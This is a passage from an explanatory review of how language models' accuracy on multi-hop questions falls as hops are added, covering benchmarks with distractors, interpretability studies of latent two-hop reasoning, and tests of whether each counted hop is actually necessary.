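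| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.6 | 15.2 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 41.6 | 37.7 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.5 | 34.2 | 42.2 |

Zhang and colleagues estimate that more lenient marking would add 8 to 15 points to scores on MuSiQue. Even then, the models would get at least four in ten two-hop answers wrong when given no irrelevant text. Failing to notice evidence is a real problem for these models, but probably not the main one.

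Accuracy in the table also does not fall steadily with hop count. Every model did worse on three hops than on two, but four of the five did better on four hops than on three, and Qwen2.5-14B did best of all on four. Its ten-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance, since there were 405 four-hop questions. One possible reason is that many of MuSiQue's four-hop questions branch instead of forming a single chain.

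A model overlooks less of what it is given when it reasons at length. Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode could score as well with 16 other documents in the list as it did with only the necessary ones. Telling it which documents to use still raised its MuSiQue score by 3 to 5 points, so longer reasoning did not fully solve the problem.

### False chains that multiply with hops

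Most of the extra documents in MuSiQue are easier to dismiss than a plausible but false chain of facts. CRiT-QA, the fictional version of MuSiQue that Yun and colleagues built, adds one false chain for every hop. All ten models they tested did worst on four-hop questions, but some lost much more than others:

| CRiT-QA, % exactly right | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 45.1 | 40.7 |
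| GPT-4o | 43.8 | 36.7 | 31.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.5 | 39.7 | 31.1 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 20.9 | 15.5 | 7.4 |

The three stronger models score almost the same on two-hop questions but are about nine points apart on four-hop questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's decline is small enough that it could be due to chance, while LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy fell by almost two-thirds.

Yun and colleagues also measured how much the false chains lowered scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 59.1% with MuSiQue's original paragraphs and 50.9% with the fictional versions. Adding the false chains lowered its score to 47.7% according to one of their tables and 44.3% according to another, a drop of 3.2 or 6.6 points. Qwen2.5-7B scored 35.0% with the original paragraphs, 24.8% with the fictional versions, and 19.3% with the false chains added. For both models, replacing real facts with fictional ones lowered scores more than adding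 false chains did.

Yun and colleagues attribute this larger loss to models having trouble setting aside remembered facts that conflict with the text. But a model can also answer questions about real facts from memory, and losing that help would lower its score even if it read the fictional paragraphs perfectly.

These comparisons pool all hop counts, so they don't show how much of the fall from two hops to four comes from the false chains. To isolate the effect of depth, a test would need to keep the number of false chains fixed while adding hops.

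### Agents that search for evidence

Sánchez (2026) comes closer to this in a September audit, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*. Sánchez built a collection of invented financial documents and wrote 41 questions that require two to five linked look-ups. Six leading models, working as agents, used tools to search and read the files. Each model tried every question three times with only the necessary documents (the clean condition) and three times with the whole collection (the buried condition). The whole collection is the same for every question, so the number of distracting documents does not grow with hop count as it does in CRiT-QA.

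| % correct | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | 5 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 8 | 9 | 17 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, clean | 100 | 92.6 | 76.5 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, buried | 100 | 77.8 | 74.5 | 66.7 |
| Claude Fable 5, clean | 100 | 96.3 | 90.2 | 66.7 |
| Claude Fable 5, buried | 100 | 81.5 | 68.0 | 71.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, clean | 100 | 88.9 | 88.0 | 57.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, buried | 91.7 | 70.4 | 66.7 | 38.1 |

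Without the extra documents, all six models answered every two-hop question correctly but scored only 55% to 86% at five hops. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 100% at two hops to 66.7% at five, with or without the extra documents. The difficulty of finding evidence among irrelevant files therefore cannot fully explain the decline.

The five-hop scores come from only seven questions, however. Running each question three times makes the results look more precise than they are, because a model that fails a question once is likely to fail it again. A single question that a model always gets wrong lowers its five-hop score by 14 points. The small number of questions probably explains some odd results, such as Claude Fable 5 scoring higher on five-hop questions when the evidence was buried than when it was not. The five-hop questions may also be harder for reasons other than length. Sánchez notes that the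 hop counts are the designer's labels, and that some questions may have shorter routes to the answer.

Some of the answers marked wrong were probably right. The grading program looked for the expected answer inside the model's answer, so it rejected correct answers written in a form it did not recognise, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". When Sánchez made it accept more forms, 46 results changed from wrong to right, about one in six of all the answers marked wrong. These 46 came from only ten questions. Sánchez treats the changes as a diagnostic, not as corrected scores. Two other questions conflicted with their own source documents.

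Grading can also distort the results of longer reasoning. On Omanic, chain of thought raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's multiple-choice score from 55% to 73%, but its exact-match score on the open-ended version fell from 21% to 15%. Gu and colleagues looked through its responses and found that the grader often could not extract the final answer from the long prose around it.

### Stopping too early or too late

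A model that finds and combines facts well still has to judge when the chain is complete. In Yadav and colleagues' study of reasoning models, human annotators sorted the responses into seven categories:

| Number of hops | Categories |
|---|---|
| As many as required | All hops correct; some hops wrong |
| Too few | All hops correct, but the chain is incomplete; some hops wrong |
| Too many | Irrelevant hops after the required ones; irrelevant hops before or among them |
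| Any number | The model misread the question |

A separate label marks responses that repeat themselves or dwell on unnecessary details, even if they use the right documents. Between 37% and 62% of responses to MuSiQue questions got this label, depending on the model.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model, had the steepest decline in the study. It scored 53% on two-hop questions, 16% on three-hop questions and 9% on four-hop questions. Yadav and colleagues call this accuracy, but they appear to count only responses with exactly the required hops, all of them correct. A model can reach the right answer without meeting this standard. DeepSeek-R1 often did so on MuSiQue, where its answer accuracy was very high but far fewer of its chains were fully correct.

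The four-hop result probably comes from about 11 questions, because the study's percentages for different models at that depth (9%, 45% and 73%) match 1, 5 and 8 out of 11. If the small model got one chain out of 11 right, its true accuracy could be from almost zero to about 40%. The drop in its accuracy from two hops to three is better evidence that it does worse on longer chains.

The most common error, taking too many hops, became more common on hard questions. On four-hop questions, 45% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's responses and 73% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's included irrelevant hops before or among the required ones. These hops accompanied wrong answers more often than irrelevant hops at the end did. Yadav and colleagues describe them as a cause of wrong answers, but a question's difficulty could cause both the irrelevant hops and the wrong answer. On HotpotQA, where unnecessary hops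 were most common, answer accuracy remained high.

The kind of question seems to matter at least as much as the number of hops. On questions that follow two chains and compare the results, such as whether the directors of two films come from the same country, 94% to 100% of responses had fully correct hops. That example draws on four documents, so it has four hops by the study's counting rule, yet even the smaller models handled questions like it well.

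Stopping early was less common, and it is not always an error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes skipped a hop on comparison questions and still answered correctly.

Agents face the same decision when they search. In Sánchez's audit, each agent had a limited search budget and had to answer once the budget ran out. When the evidence was buried, Claude Fable 5 ran out in 55% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 20%. Claude Fable 5 got 72% of these forced answers right, compared with 87% of the answers it chose to give. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 44% and 88%. The hardest questions probably use up the most budget, so it is unclear how much a larger budget would have helped.

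Gemini 3.1 Pro never ran out of budget, but the share of its runs that ended in a wrong answer rose from 15% to 33% when the evidence was buried. In some of these runs, the model probably stopped searching too soon. In others, it may have found the right document but misread it. The audit does not separate the two. The models' stated confidence gave little indication that a chain was incomplete. With the evidence buried, 72% of their wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100, though the share was about half under a provisional regrading.

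Models fail in a similar mix of ways on longer chains. *SCoRE* (2025) contains 100,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English, with chains of 2 to 11 hops. A program generated the questions from sets of entities, relations and logical rules about everyday situations. The models tested included o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and the best one got 69.8% of all questions right and 47.9% of the hard ones. The scores are broken down by difficulty rather than hop count, so they don't show how much accuracy falls with each extra hop. The errors often came from gaps in rare knowledge and from inconsistent logic, but models also failed simple questions by reading too much into them.

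## What happens inside the model as hops are added

On Omanic, models often failed to combine facts they had learned unless they wrote out their reasoning. The structure of the transformer, the type of network used in nearly all language models, partly explains this.

### Two look-ups in a single pass

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each input token. The hidden states pass through a fixed number of layers, one after another. Each layer has attention heads, which weight earlier tokens by relevance and copy information from them to the current token. Each layer also has a feed-forward network, which adds information the model learned in training. After the final layer, the model uses the last token's hidden state to produce the next token.

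*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) uses the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" A model that has to answer immediately could do so in two stages. In the earlier layers, it retrieves the performer, John Lennon. Lennon is the bridge entity, represented at this point only by a pattern in a hidden state. Attention heads carry that pattern to the end of the question, where later layers use it to retrieve Lennon's spouse, Yoko Ono.

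A model can combine two facts in a single pass only if it stores them in the right order, with the first fact in an earlier layer than the second. Information only moves up through the layers during a pass, and earlier research suggests that a model stores each fact mostly in a few neighbouring layers. If the performer of "Imagine" is stored in layer 20 and Lennon's marriage in layer 10, the model identifies Lennon too late to look up his spouse. Balesni and colleagues point out that two facts scattered at random across the layers would be in the right order half the time. The chance would be one in six for three facts and one in 24 for four. The real chances are probably better, because a model may store the same fact in several places.

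Writing down the bridge entity removes this limit. Once the model has written "John Lennon", those words enter at the first layer, and the second look-up can use every layer. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* describes a way to measure the limit by finding the longest path through the computation that does not pass through anything a person can read, such as written reasoning. In an ordinary transformer that answers immediately, the number of layers caps the length of this path, however long the question is.

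### Tests on real facts

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tested whether 41 models could answer questions by working out an intermediate fact, the bridge entity, without writing it down. One example asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could get this right without working out the year, because Johansson and the United States appear together in many texts. To exclude such cases, they kept only the 7,232 questions whose subject and answer never appeared together in a collection of 4.8 billion documents. They also discarded questions that a model still got right with the subject removed, and questions where it wrote out the bridge entity before answering.

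On questions for which it knew both facts, GPT-4o got 7.6% right when answering immediately and 92.8% with chain of thought. Without chain of thought, it got 84.5% right when the bridge entity was a country and 5.7% when it was a year. The 7.6% almost entirely reflects the year questions, because 6,975 of these questions had a year as the bridge entity and only 166 had a country.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the bridge entity inside a smaller model, Mistral 7B. They took the hidden state at the end of a phrase such as "the year Scarlett Johansson was born", inserted it into an unrelated prompt, and checked whether the model output the year. The model output the bridge entity more often for countries than for years, which fits the two-stage account. The researchers suspect that facts about countries appear together more often in training data, but they did not test this.

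Companies rarely publish their training data, so the filter can't guarantee that the subject and the answer never appeared together in it. Yang and colleagues could check this for OLMo 7B, because its training data is public. For 110 suitable questions, OLMo learned both facts at some point in training. It answered only 13 of these questions correctly at any stage, and in 12 of those 13 it had learned the separate facts first. So even a small model can combine facts that never appeared together in its training data, but it rarely does.

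By January 2026, the best models were doing much better on multi-hop questions whose intermediate answer is a number. In Greenblatt's test, where the intermediate answer is usually a number such as an age or an atomic number, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions right, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4. Greenblatt chose question types with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time.

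The main objection is that users can't turn off Gemini's reasoning. Greenblatt worked around this by starting the model's answer for it, allowing at most 20 tokens, and marking any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. Greenblatt estimated a bit less than a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had substantially inflated the scores.

A related test suggests that the difficulty lies in doing look-ups one after another. Gemini 3 Pro got 89% right when it had to add two facts, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death. When it had to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum, it got 36%. It can retrieve the first two facts side by side, but it can't look up the element until it has the sum. (The two versions used slightly different mixes of facts.)

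But the number of layers is not the only limit. Without the count from 1 to 300 after each question, Gemini correctly answered only 46% of two-hop questions and 18% of three-hop questions. The count's extra tokens add no layers, but they may help by giving the model more places to attempt each look-up.

Gemini's scores also fall faster than a constant loss per hop would predict. If each hop after the first multiplied accuracy by 0.6, Gemini would answer 36% of three-hop questions correctly, close to the actual 34%, and 22% of four-hop questions. But it did little better than chance on four hops. A shortage of layers would produce a sudden drop like this, though the four-hop questions also combined different facts.

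### Invented facts

Balesni and colleagues ruled out memorised answers by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned (trained further) four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on the marriages and birthplaces of fictional people. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing. For 450 such pairs of facts, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, to teach the models to combine facts. For another 243 pairs, it included only the separate facts.

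The models learned the separate facts in this second group. They did well on the two-hop questions when they used chain of thought, but no better than chance without it.

The order in which the layers store the facts can't be the whole explanation. Balesni and colleagues retrained Llama 3 8B, updating only its lower layers on the first facts and only the layers above them on the second, but it still did no better than chance. Rewarding the model during training for representing the bridge entity partway through its layers didn't help either. The model learned to do this for the training questions, but not for new ones.

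Llama 3 8B did succeed on some two-hop questions when the two facts appeared in the same training document or in the same prompt. It also succeeded on some when the first fact was invented and the second was real. For example, the model learned the favourite programming languages of fictional people and was then asked who created a given person's favourite language. On average across 17 such sets of invented facts, it got over 99% of the first facts right, about 65% of the second facts, and about 20% of the two-hop questions. It therefore combined the facts in roughly a third of the cases where it got both right. Balesni and colleagues were surprised by this success and could not explain why one real fact was enough.

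In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on made-up facts and on two-hop questions that combined some of them. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had been the second hop of another training question, but never did if that fact had appeared only on its own. The first fact did not need to have appeared in any two-hop question.

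Zhang and colleagues traced the failure to the upper layers. The model had usually identified the bridge entity by layer 5. When it answers a single-hop question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into a word, so training on single facts never teaches the upper layers to look up a fact from a hidden state. Balesni and colleagues had similarly guessed that a representation suited to producing a name may not be suited to starting a new look-up.

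This would explain why one real fact was enough. Llama 3 8B's original training probably included many of the real facts as second hops, whereas the invented birthplaces had never appeared as second hops. If so, the model should fail when a real first fact is followed by an invented second one. The evidence comes from a very small network and artificial data, so this is only a plausible account of large models.

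### Whether the bridge entity comes first

The two-stage account may not extend to longer chains. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE, a set of two- to four-hop questions about real facts. Like Yang and colleagues, they inserted hidden states into other prompts to find the earliest layer at which each entity in a chain could be read.

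On two-hop questions, the bridge entity appeared before the answer, as expected. On four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer appeared first, at layer 4.2 on average at the end of the question, while the first bridge entity appeared at layer 5.6 at the question's subject. Liu and colleagues propose that models retrieve many associated facts at once in the lower layers and select the answer in the higher ones. The evidence is weaker for GPT-J, where the first bridge entity still appeared well before the final answer on average.

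The questions themselves may explain the reversal. Among questions whose single hops it answered correctly, Llama 3 8B got 59% of the two-hop, 41% of the three-hop, and 41% of the four-hop questions right. A model this small is unlikely to have done four look-ups in a row when Gemini 3 Pro could barely do so in Greenblatt's test. It probably reached many of the answers by association, which would also explain why they appeared so early. If so, the reversal is weak evidence about how a model works through a chain when it needs every hop.

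### How far newer models get

Recent models can follow longer chains without writing out the steps, but mostly when the facts are in the prompt. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models with reasoning switched off, using chains of up to six facts from Wikidata, a public database. In one version, the models had to rely on memory, and the test included a chain only if the model could answer each of its hops separately. In another, the prompt supplied the facts with invented names, mixed with 16 false chains.

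From memory, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models got between 37% and 64% of two-hop questions right, and at most 12% from four hops on. With the facts in the prompt, all three got every two-hop question right. Kimi's results for longer chains were:

| Hops | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi, facts in the prompt, % correct | 100 | 99 | 81 | 58 | 29 |

Kimi lost a larger share of its remaining accuracy with each extra hop. It lost about a fifth going from three hops to four, and half going from five to six. A constant error rate per hop would reduce accuracy by the same share each time, so this looks more like a model approaching a capacity limit.

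A model can answer questions with many more hops when the facts are in the prompt, even though it has the same number of layers. Attention heads can follow a chain that is already in the text, which may take fewer layers per hop than retrieving each fact from memory. When the prompt stated the facts with real names, so that models could use both the prompt and memory, they still answered 36% to 71% of six-hop questions correctly.

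Detkov and colleagues also gave the three models a random network of 50 to 60 nodes as a list of links. The models named a direct neighbour of a given node 99% to 100% of the time, but a node exactly two links away only 9% to 40% of the time. By a rough calculation, a random guess would be right about 15% of the time. Finding a node two links away in this network is harder than following a single chain, because each node has about three neighbours and the model must rule out nodes that also have a shorter route.

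Two-hop reasoning can be hard for a model with less training, even when the prompt contains every fact. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, had to combine short statements about birth years. None reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. The largest transformers reached about 50%, but lost most of that advantage over guessing when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

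OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seems to get further from memory than earlier models. Subramani gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol 24 handwritten questions and told them to answer immediately. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for either model. Four of the questions ask for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one whose name a certain capital's airport bears, and each version identifies the capital less directly:

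| Where the question starts | GPT-6 Astra, % correct | GPT-5.6 Sol, % correct | Tries per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100 | 30 | 20 |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70 | 0 | 50 |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 | 50 |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Having to retrieve Einstein's birthplace, a well-known fact, cut Astra's score from 62% to 20%. The extra hop was easy, so the length of the chain is the more likely cause. Subramani estimates that Astra can manage about four or five hops, compared with two or three for Sol. But each row is only one question asked many times, and Subramani chose these examples as especially instructive. Astra may also have skipped some steps.

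A change of design may be one reason for the improvement. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has begun using recurrent depth, in which hidden states pass through the same layers more than once. Zhang and colleagues found that a similar design fixed the failure in their small transformer. They gave the top four layers the same weights as the bottom four, so that both look-ups used the same weights. The model then learned to answer every kind of two-hop question they had tested.

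Subramani suspects that repeated passes help Astra in much the same way, by giving it another chance to retrieve facts stored in its early layers. But Astra's longest path of unwritten computation is apparently less than twice as long as GPT-4's. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, points out that making a model larger also adds unwritten computation. The cause of the improvement is unclear without a comparison between Astra and a similar model that lacks the repeated layers.

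### Competing signals in written reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, each hop can use all of the model's layers, so the limit on latent reasoning can't explain why accuracy still falls over dozens of written steps. In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for another cause in four small open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-3, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B). They used seven tasks in which the number of steps can grow while the method stays the same, including multiplying long numbers, counting objects, and a parity task in which the model follows 10 to 50 actions to work out whether a total is odd or even.

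Li and colleagues sorted the errors in each task into about five to ten types and found that one or two types accounted for most of the errors. In the parity task with 50 actions, 78.6% of errors came from recalling the wrong name. In the three tasks they plotted for Qwen2.5-7B, these main types became much more common as steps were added, while the other types combined changed little.

They then examined Qwen2.5-7B at the exact tokens where these errors occur, comparing cases where it went wrong with cases where it did not. Of its 784 attention heads, a few in the upper layers are mainly responsible for writing the answer into the hidden state. Largely the same heads did this for right and wrong tokens. When the model went wrong, these heads still carried a signal for the right token, but a stronger one for the wrong token.

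In the lower and middle layers, the heads that supported right tokens were almost entirely separate from the heads that supported wrong ones. Li and colleagues tested the role of each head by setting its output to zero. In the parity task, doing this to any one of four heads raised the probability of the right token by about 0.6 on average at points where the model had gone wrong, and generally left correct predictions intact. The model was therefore capable of continuing correctly at the points where it went wrong, but other heads outweighed the ones that supported the right token.

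Li and colleagues built a program that corrects errors while a model is still working by switching off heads. It steps in when the model's next-token prediction is unusually uncertain. A small language model trained for this purpose picks three heads from a list of eight to ten. The program switches off each of the three separately and takes a majority vote of the results. In a second version, Li and colleagues gave the program the exact locations of the errors.

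| Average over seven tasks, % correct | Original model | Heads switched off | Heads switched off, error positions supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.7 | 48.5 | 61.3 |
| Phi-3 | 32.2 | 37.1 | 41.7 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 37.5 | 43.9 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5 | 82.1 | 86.1 |

The gains are modest, and with about 100 problems per task, the 1.6-point gain for Qwen3-8B could be due to chance. Competing heads also seem to explain only some of the failures. Even with the error positions supplied, Qwen2.5-7B got almost four in ten problems wrong, and LLaMA3-8B solved no multiplication problems with or without the intervention. The same heads, or the same kind of competition, may not cause errors in much larger reasoning models.

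Li and colleagues hypothesize that extra steps intensify the competition between heads. There is some evidence that each recall of a name becomes more error-prone in longer problems. If wrong names became more common only because the model had more names to recall, other errors that can happen at any step should have grown in proportion, but they hardly grew.

The number of steps may still not be the cause. Longer problems usually contain more text, as Li and colleagues note, so the model has more wrong names to confuse with the right one. A better test would compare the strength of the competing heads at the same step in short and long chains that contain the same number of names.

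## Whether every counted hop is needed to answer

A question's hop count is the number of steps its designer intended, but a solver may need fewer. If many four-hop questions can be answered in two hops, a model will seem capable of four-hop reasoning that the questions didn't require. If the shortcuts are mostly in the two-hop questions, the drop in scores from two hops to four will look steeper than it is. Scores by hop count can therefore understate or overstate brittleness unless someone has checked which hops are necessary.

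### Where shortcuts come from

The simplest shortcut is to remember the answer because it often appears with the question's subject, as the United States does with Scarlett Johansson. Yang and colleagues also warn that a model may pick the answer that most often follows a phrase, such as "United States" after "the country of", whoever the question is about. They found that 85% of the questions in an earlier data set were open to shortcuts.

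Stronger models can answer more questions from memory. *Hi-Q* (2026) reports that, with no documents, GPT-4o-mini got 13.1% of a sample of MuSiQue questions exactly right and GPT-5 got 25.0%. The same data set can therefore become a weaker test of reasoning as models improve.

Memory also helps when the facts are in the prompt. Detkov and colleagues found that models did much better on six-hop chains when the prompt used real names (36% to 71%) than when it used invented ones (4% to 29%) or gave no facts (2% to 6%). A model may be using memory to fill in a hop it failed to follow in the text, or to rule out the false chains.

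A solver can also skip a hop when only one candidate fits the question. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) describes a HotpotQA question that asks for the former name of the animal protected by a certain nature reserve. The solver is supposed to learn that the reserve protects bonobos, then look up their former name. But only one of the ten paragraphs supplied describes an animal, so the solver can take the name from that paragraph without looking up the reserve.

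Min and colleagues checked 100 HotpotQA bridge questions, which link two paragraphs through a shared entity, and found that only 27 needed more than one hop. In 35, the irrelevant paragraphs left a shortcut open, usually because they contained no other candidate answer of the right type. Another 26 included conditions that a solver could ignore, eight were really single-hop questions, and four had faulty answers. Graduate students could use these shortcuts too, scoring 87 F1 on a sample of bridge questions with all ten paragraphs and 82 with one of the two necessary paragraphs withheld.

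Some questions labelled multi-hop need fewer hops than the label suggests. *PRISM* (2026) hand-labels 50 of the 282 multi-hop questions in LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations. The results suggest that only about 17 of the 282 depend on a bridge entity that the question doesn't name, although the true number could be from 6 to 47.

Tasks that repeat a rule also have shortcuts. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes models that do arithmetic without written steps by treating the order of the operations as irrelevant. This works on questions that follow a fixed template but fails when the premises come in random order.

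### Early attempts to block shortcuts

Two studies from 2024 tried to prevent these shortcuts. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler, 2024) added paragraphs to HotpotQA questions to create a second, false reasoning chain. One question asks who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 vehicular combat game by Bally Midway. GPT-4 correctly answered Adam Dawes, but changed its answer to Jonathan Fields when it was also given paragraphs about a 1983 Atari game and Fields's remake of it.

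With four such paragraphs, GPT-3.5's F1 score fell from 78.5 to 43.1, and GPT-4's fell by 14 points. Bhuiya and colleagues also tried older distractors, which only shared words with the question, on three open models and found no such effect. This suggests that language models were relying on subtler cues than the word overlap used by earlier systems. But the lower scores show only that the questions got harder, and the models might still have skipped a hop in the questions they got right.

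In *CofCA*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) rewrote Wikipedia passages so that the facts were no longer true, to keep models from answering from memory. GPT-4 got 69.9% of HotpotQA questions exactly right, but only 53.1% of two-hop questions about the rewritten passages. The two sets contained different questions, so the second may have been harder for other reasons. When they rewrote passages from HotpotQA itself, GPT-4's score fell by about 8 points instead of 17.

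They also asked the models about each hop individually. Of the two-hop questions that GPT-4 answered correctly, 18% had at least one hop that it got wrong when asked about it separately. For GPT-3.5 the share was 57%. The true shares are probably lower, because the exact-match marking rejects correct answers that are worded differently.

### Deleting the evidence for one step

A more direct test is to remove the evidence for one hop and see whether the model still gets the answer. *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, September 2026) did this with DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. Each model answered a question with all the evidence, then with the evidence for each hop deleted in turn. As a control, Tao and colleagues also deleted irrelevant text of similar length.

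They summarise the results as the Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR):

BNR = (1/|I⁺|) × Σ over i in I⁺ of [(1/|Hᵢ|) × Σ over h in Hᵢ of (1 − Dᵢₕ)]

Here I⁺ is the set of questions that the model answers correctly with all the evidence, and Hᵢ is the set of hops in question i. Dᵢₕ is 1 if the model still answers question i correctly without the evidence for hop h, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model correctly answers a two-hop question and a four-hop question, and exactly one deletion in each makes it fail. The questions score 50% and 25%, and the BNR weights them equally regardless of their number of hops, so it is 37.5%.

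These are averages for the three models:

| Data set | % correct, all evidence | % correct, irrelevant text deleted | % correct, one hop's evidence deleted | BNR, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 | 27.4 |
| HotpotQA | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 | 16.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 | 17.0 |
| FalseCoTQA (adds false chains) | 63.8 | 59.9 | 36.3 | 43.5 |
| Bhuiya and colleagues' false chains | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 | 48.9 |

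On the three standard data sets, answers stayed correct after roughly three-quarters or more of the deletions. The MuSiQue questions had 2.6 hops on average, so a BNR of 27.4% means less than one hop per question was necessary. Even with false chains added, more than half of the deletions made no difference.

Part of the low BNR on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA may come from guessing. Both include questions that compare two things, and a model that has lost half the evidence for a comparison can still guess right about half the time.

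BNR was lowest on 81 questions that Tao and colleagues selected from FRAMES, a set of questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles. The models got 97.5% to 98.8% right with all the evidence, and their BNR was 6.6% to 8.1%. But FRAMES doesn't label its hops, so a model had to infer them. Tao and colleagues deleted the passage quoted for each hop, along with matching text elsewhere, and left the rest of the articles in place. Long articles can state a fact more than once, so the deleted fact may have remained in other words.

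The BNR seems to depend much more on the questions than on the model. On each standard data set, the three models' BNRs were within five points of one another. The BNR is therefore more useful for checking a benchmark than for comparing models.

### How Tao and colleagues rebuilt the questions

Tao and colleagues then rebuilt the questions to make every hop necessary. In their example, about a manuscript displayed in a museum, they first replaced the real names with invented ones so that a model couldn't answer from memory. They then added the new facts to the existing passages, which now say that Evan Hale's son wrote *Winter Letters* and that the Harbor Museum displays it. They split some facts in two, so that one sentence lists *Winter Letters* as catalogue entry E7 and another names the museum that displays entry E7.

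Finally, they add complete false paths. Hale's nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is in the West Museum. A model that only looks for a manuscript in a museum now finds two, and has to check how each writer is related to Hale. The researchers fixed the final questions before running any deletion tests, so they could not select questions based on the results. Human reviewers accepted 98 of 100 sampled questions. The other two had a pronoun that referred to the wrong person.

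Rebuilding 790 MuSiQue questions raised the average BNR from 27.4% to 94.4%, and the models still answered 68.5% to 83.5% of them correctly. Rebuilding the FRAMES questions raised BNR to about 89%. About two-thirds of the models' wrong answers to the rebuilt MuSiQue questions were the exact endpoint of a false path.

Tao and colleagues tested each change separately on 73 of the MuSiQue questions:

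| Version of the questions | % correct | BNR, % |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.9 | 23.3 |
| Invented names and rewritten evidence | 93.0 | 57.9 |
| The same, with false paths that may go wrong at the tested hop or a later one | 89.8 | 85.2 |
| The same, with false paths that go wrong only at the tested hop | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Both kinds of false path | 82.8 | 91.3 |

Invented names account for about half of the rise in BNR. Their effect probably comes mainly from the last hop, because deleting that hop's evidence removes the invented answer from the text. With this sample's mix of two-, three- and four-hop questions, last-hop deletions alone would produce a BNR of about 41%. By the same rough calculation, deleting an earlier hop's evidence made the models fail in under a third of cases when there were no false paths, and in about 85% when there were both kinds of false path. Without a rival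 candidate, a model can usually skip the early hops even if it has never seen the names before.

### Why the scores spread out

Tao and colleagues applied the same method to LongBench v2, a multiple-choice test on long documents. They gave 16 models 216 of its questions and 216 rebuilt ones in the same format. Scores on the originals ranged from 58.3% to 72.2%, a spread of 13.9 points. On the rebuilt questions, they ranged from 35.2% for Qwen 3.7 Max to 94.4% for Claude Opus 5, a spread of 59.2 points.

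One reason is that the original questions rarely depend on any particular passage. Deleting a random fifth of the text lowered three models' scores by only 1.4 to 2.3 points. The rebuilt questions spread the necessary facts across the document, and the same deletion lowered these models' scores by 11.4 to 23.8 points on an open-ended version. The rebuilt test also changed the wrong choices so that each is the endpoint of a false path. A model that makes a mistake along the chain can therefore find a plausible wrong answer among the options.

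But the rebuilt questions are not really the same as the originals, because Tao and colleagues built each chain from fictional facts and used the original question only as a guide to the style of task. So the spread is wider partly because models differ more at following chains through long documents than at whatever mixture of skills the originals require. It isn't evidence that the models' reasoning in general differs by 59 points. The BNR of more than 96% on the rebuilt questions comes from three models that got only 27% to 41% of those questions right in the open-ended version. Tao and colleagues did not measure this for Claude Opus 5.

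### Questions that don't spell out the path

Even if every hop is necessary, a question can make the chain easier by describing it. "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?" specifies three look-ups and their order. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Deep Search*, call this a path hint. Other questions give a specification hint, which lists enough attributes of the answer to identify it, for example that he is a radio presenter and former footballer whose wife was a political candidate in 2007.

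One question in WebDetective, a benchmark by Song and colleagues, is simply "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" They hid names in the copy of Wikipedia that agents search, so an agent can reach each entity only from the page before it in the chain. The agent has to find the route through the brother and stepmother on its own. The benchmark has 200 questions of two to four hops. Song and colleagues kept a question only if Qwen3-235B failed without the evidence, succeeded with all of it, and failed whenever any one piece was missing.

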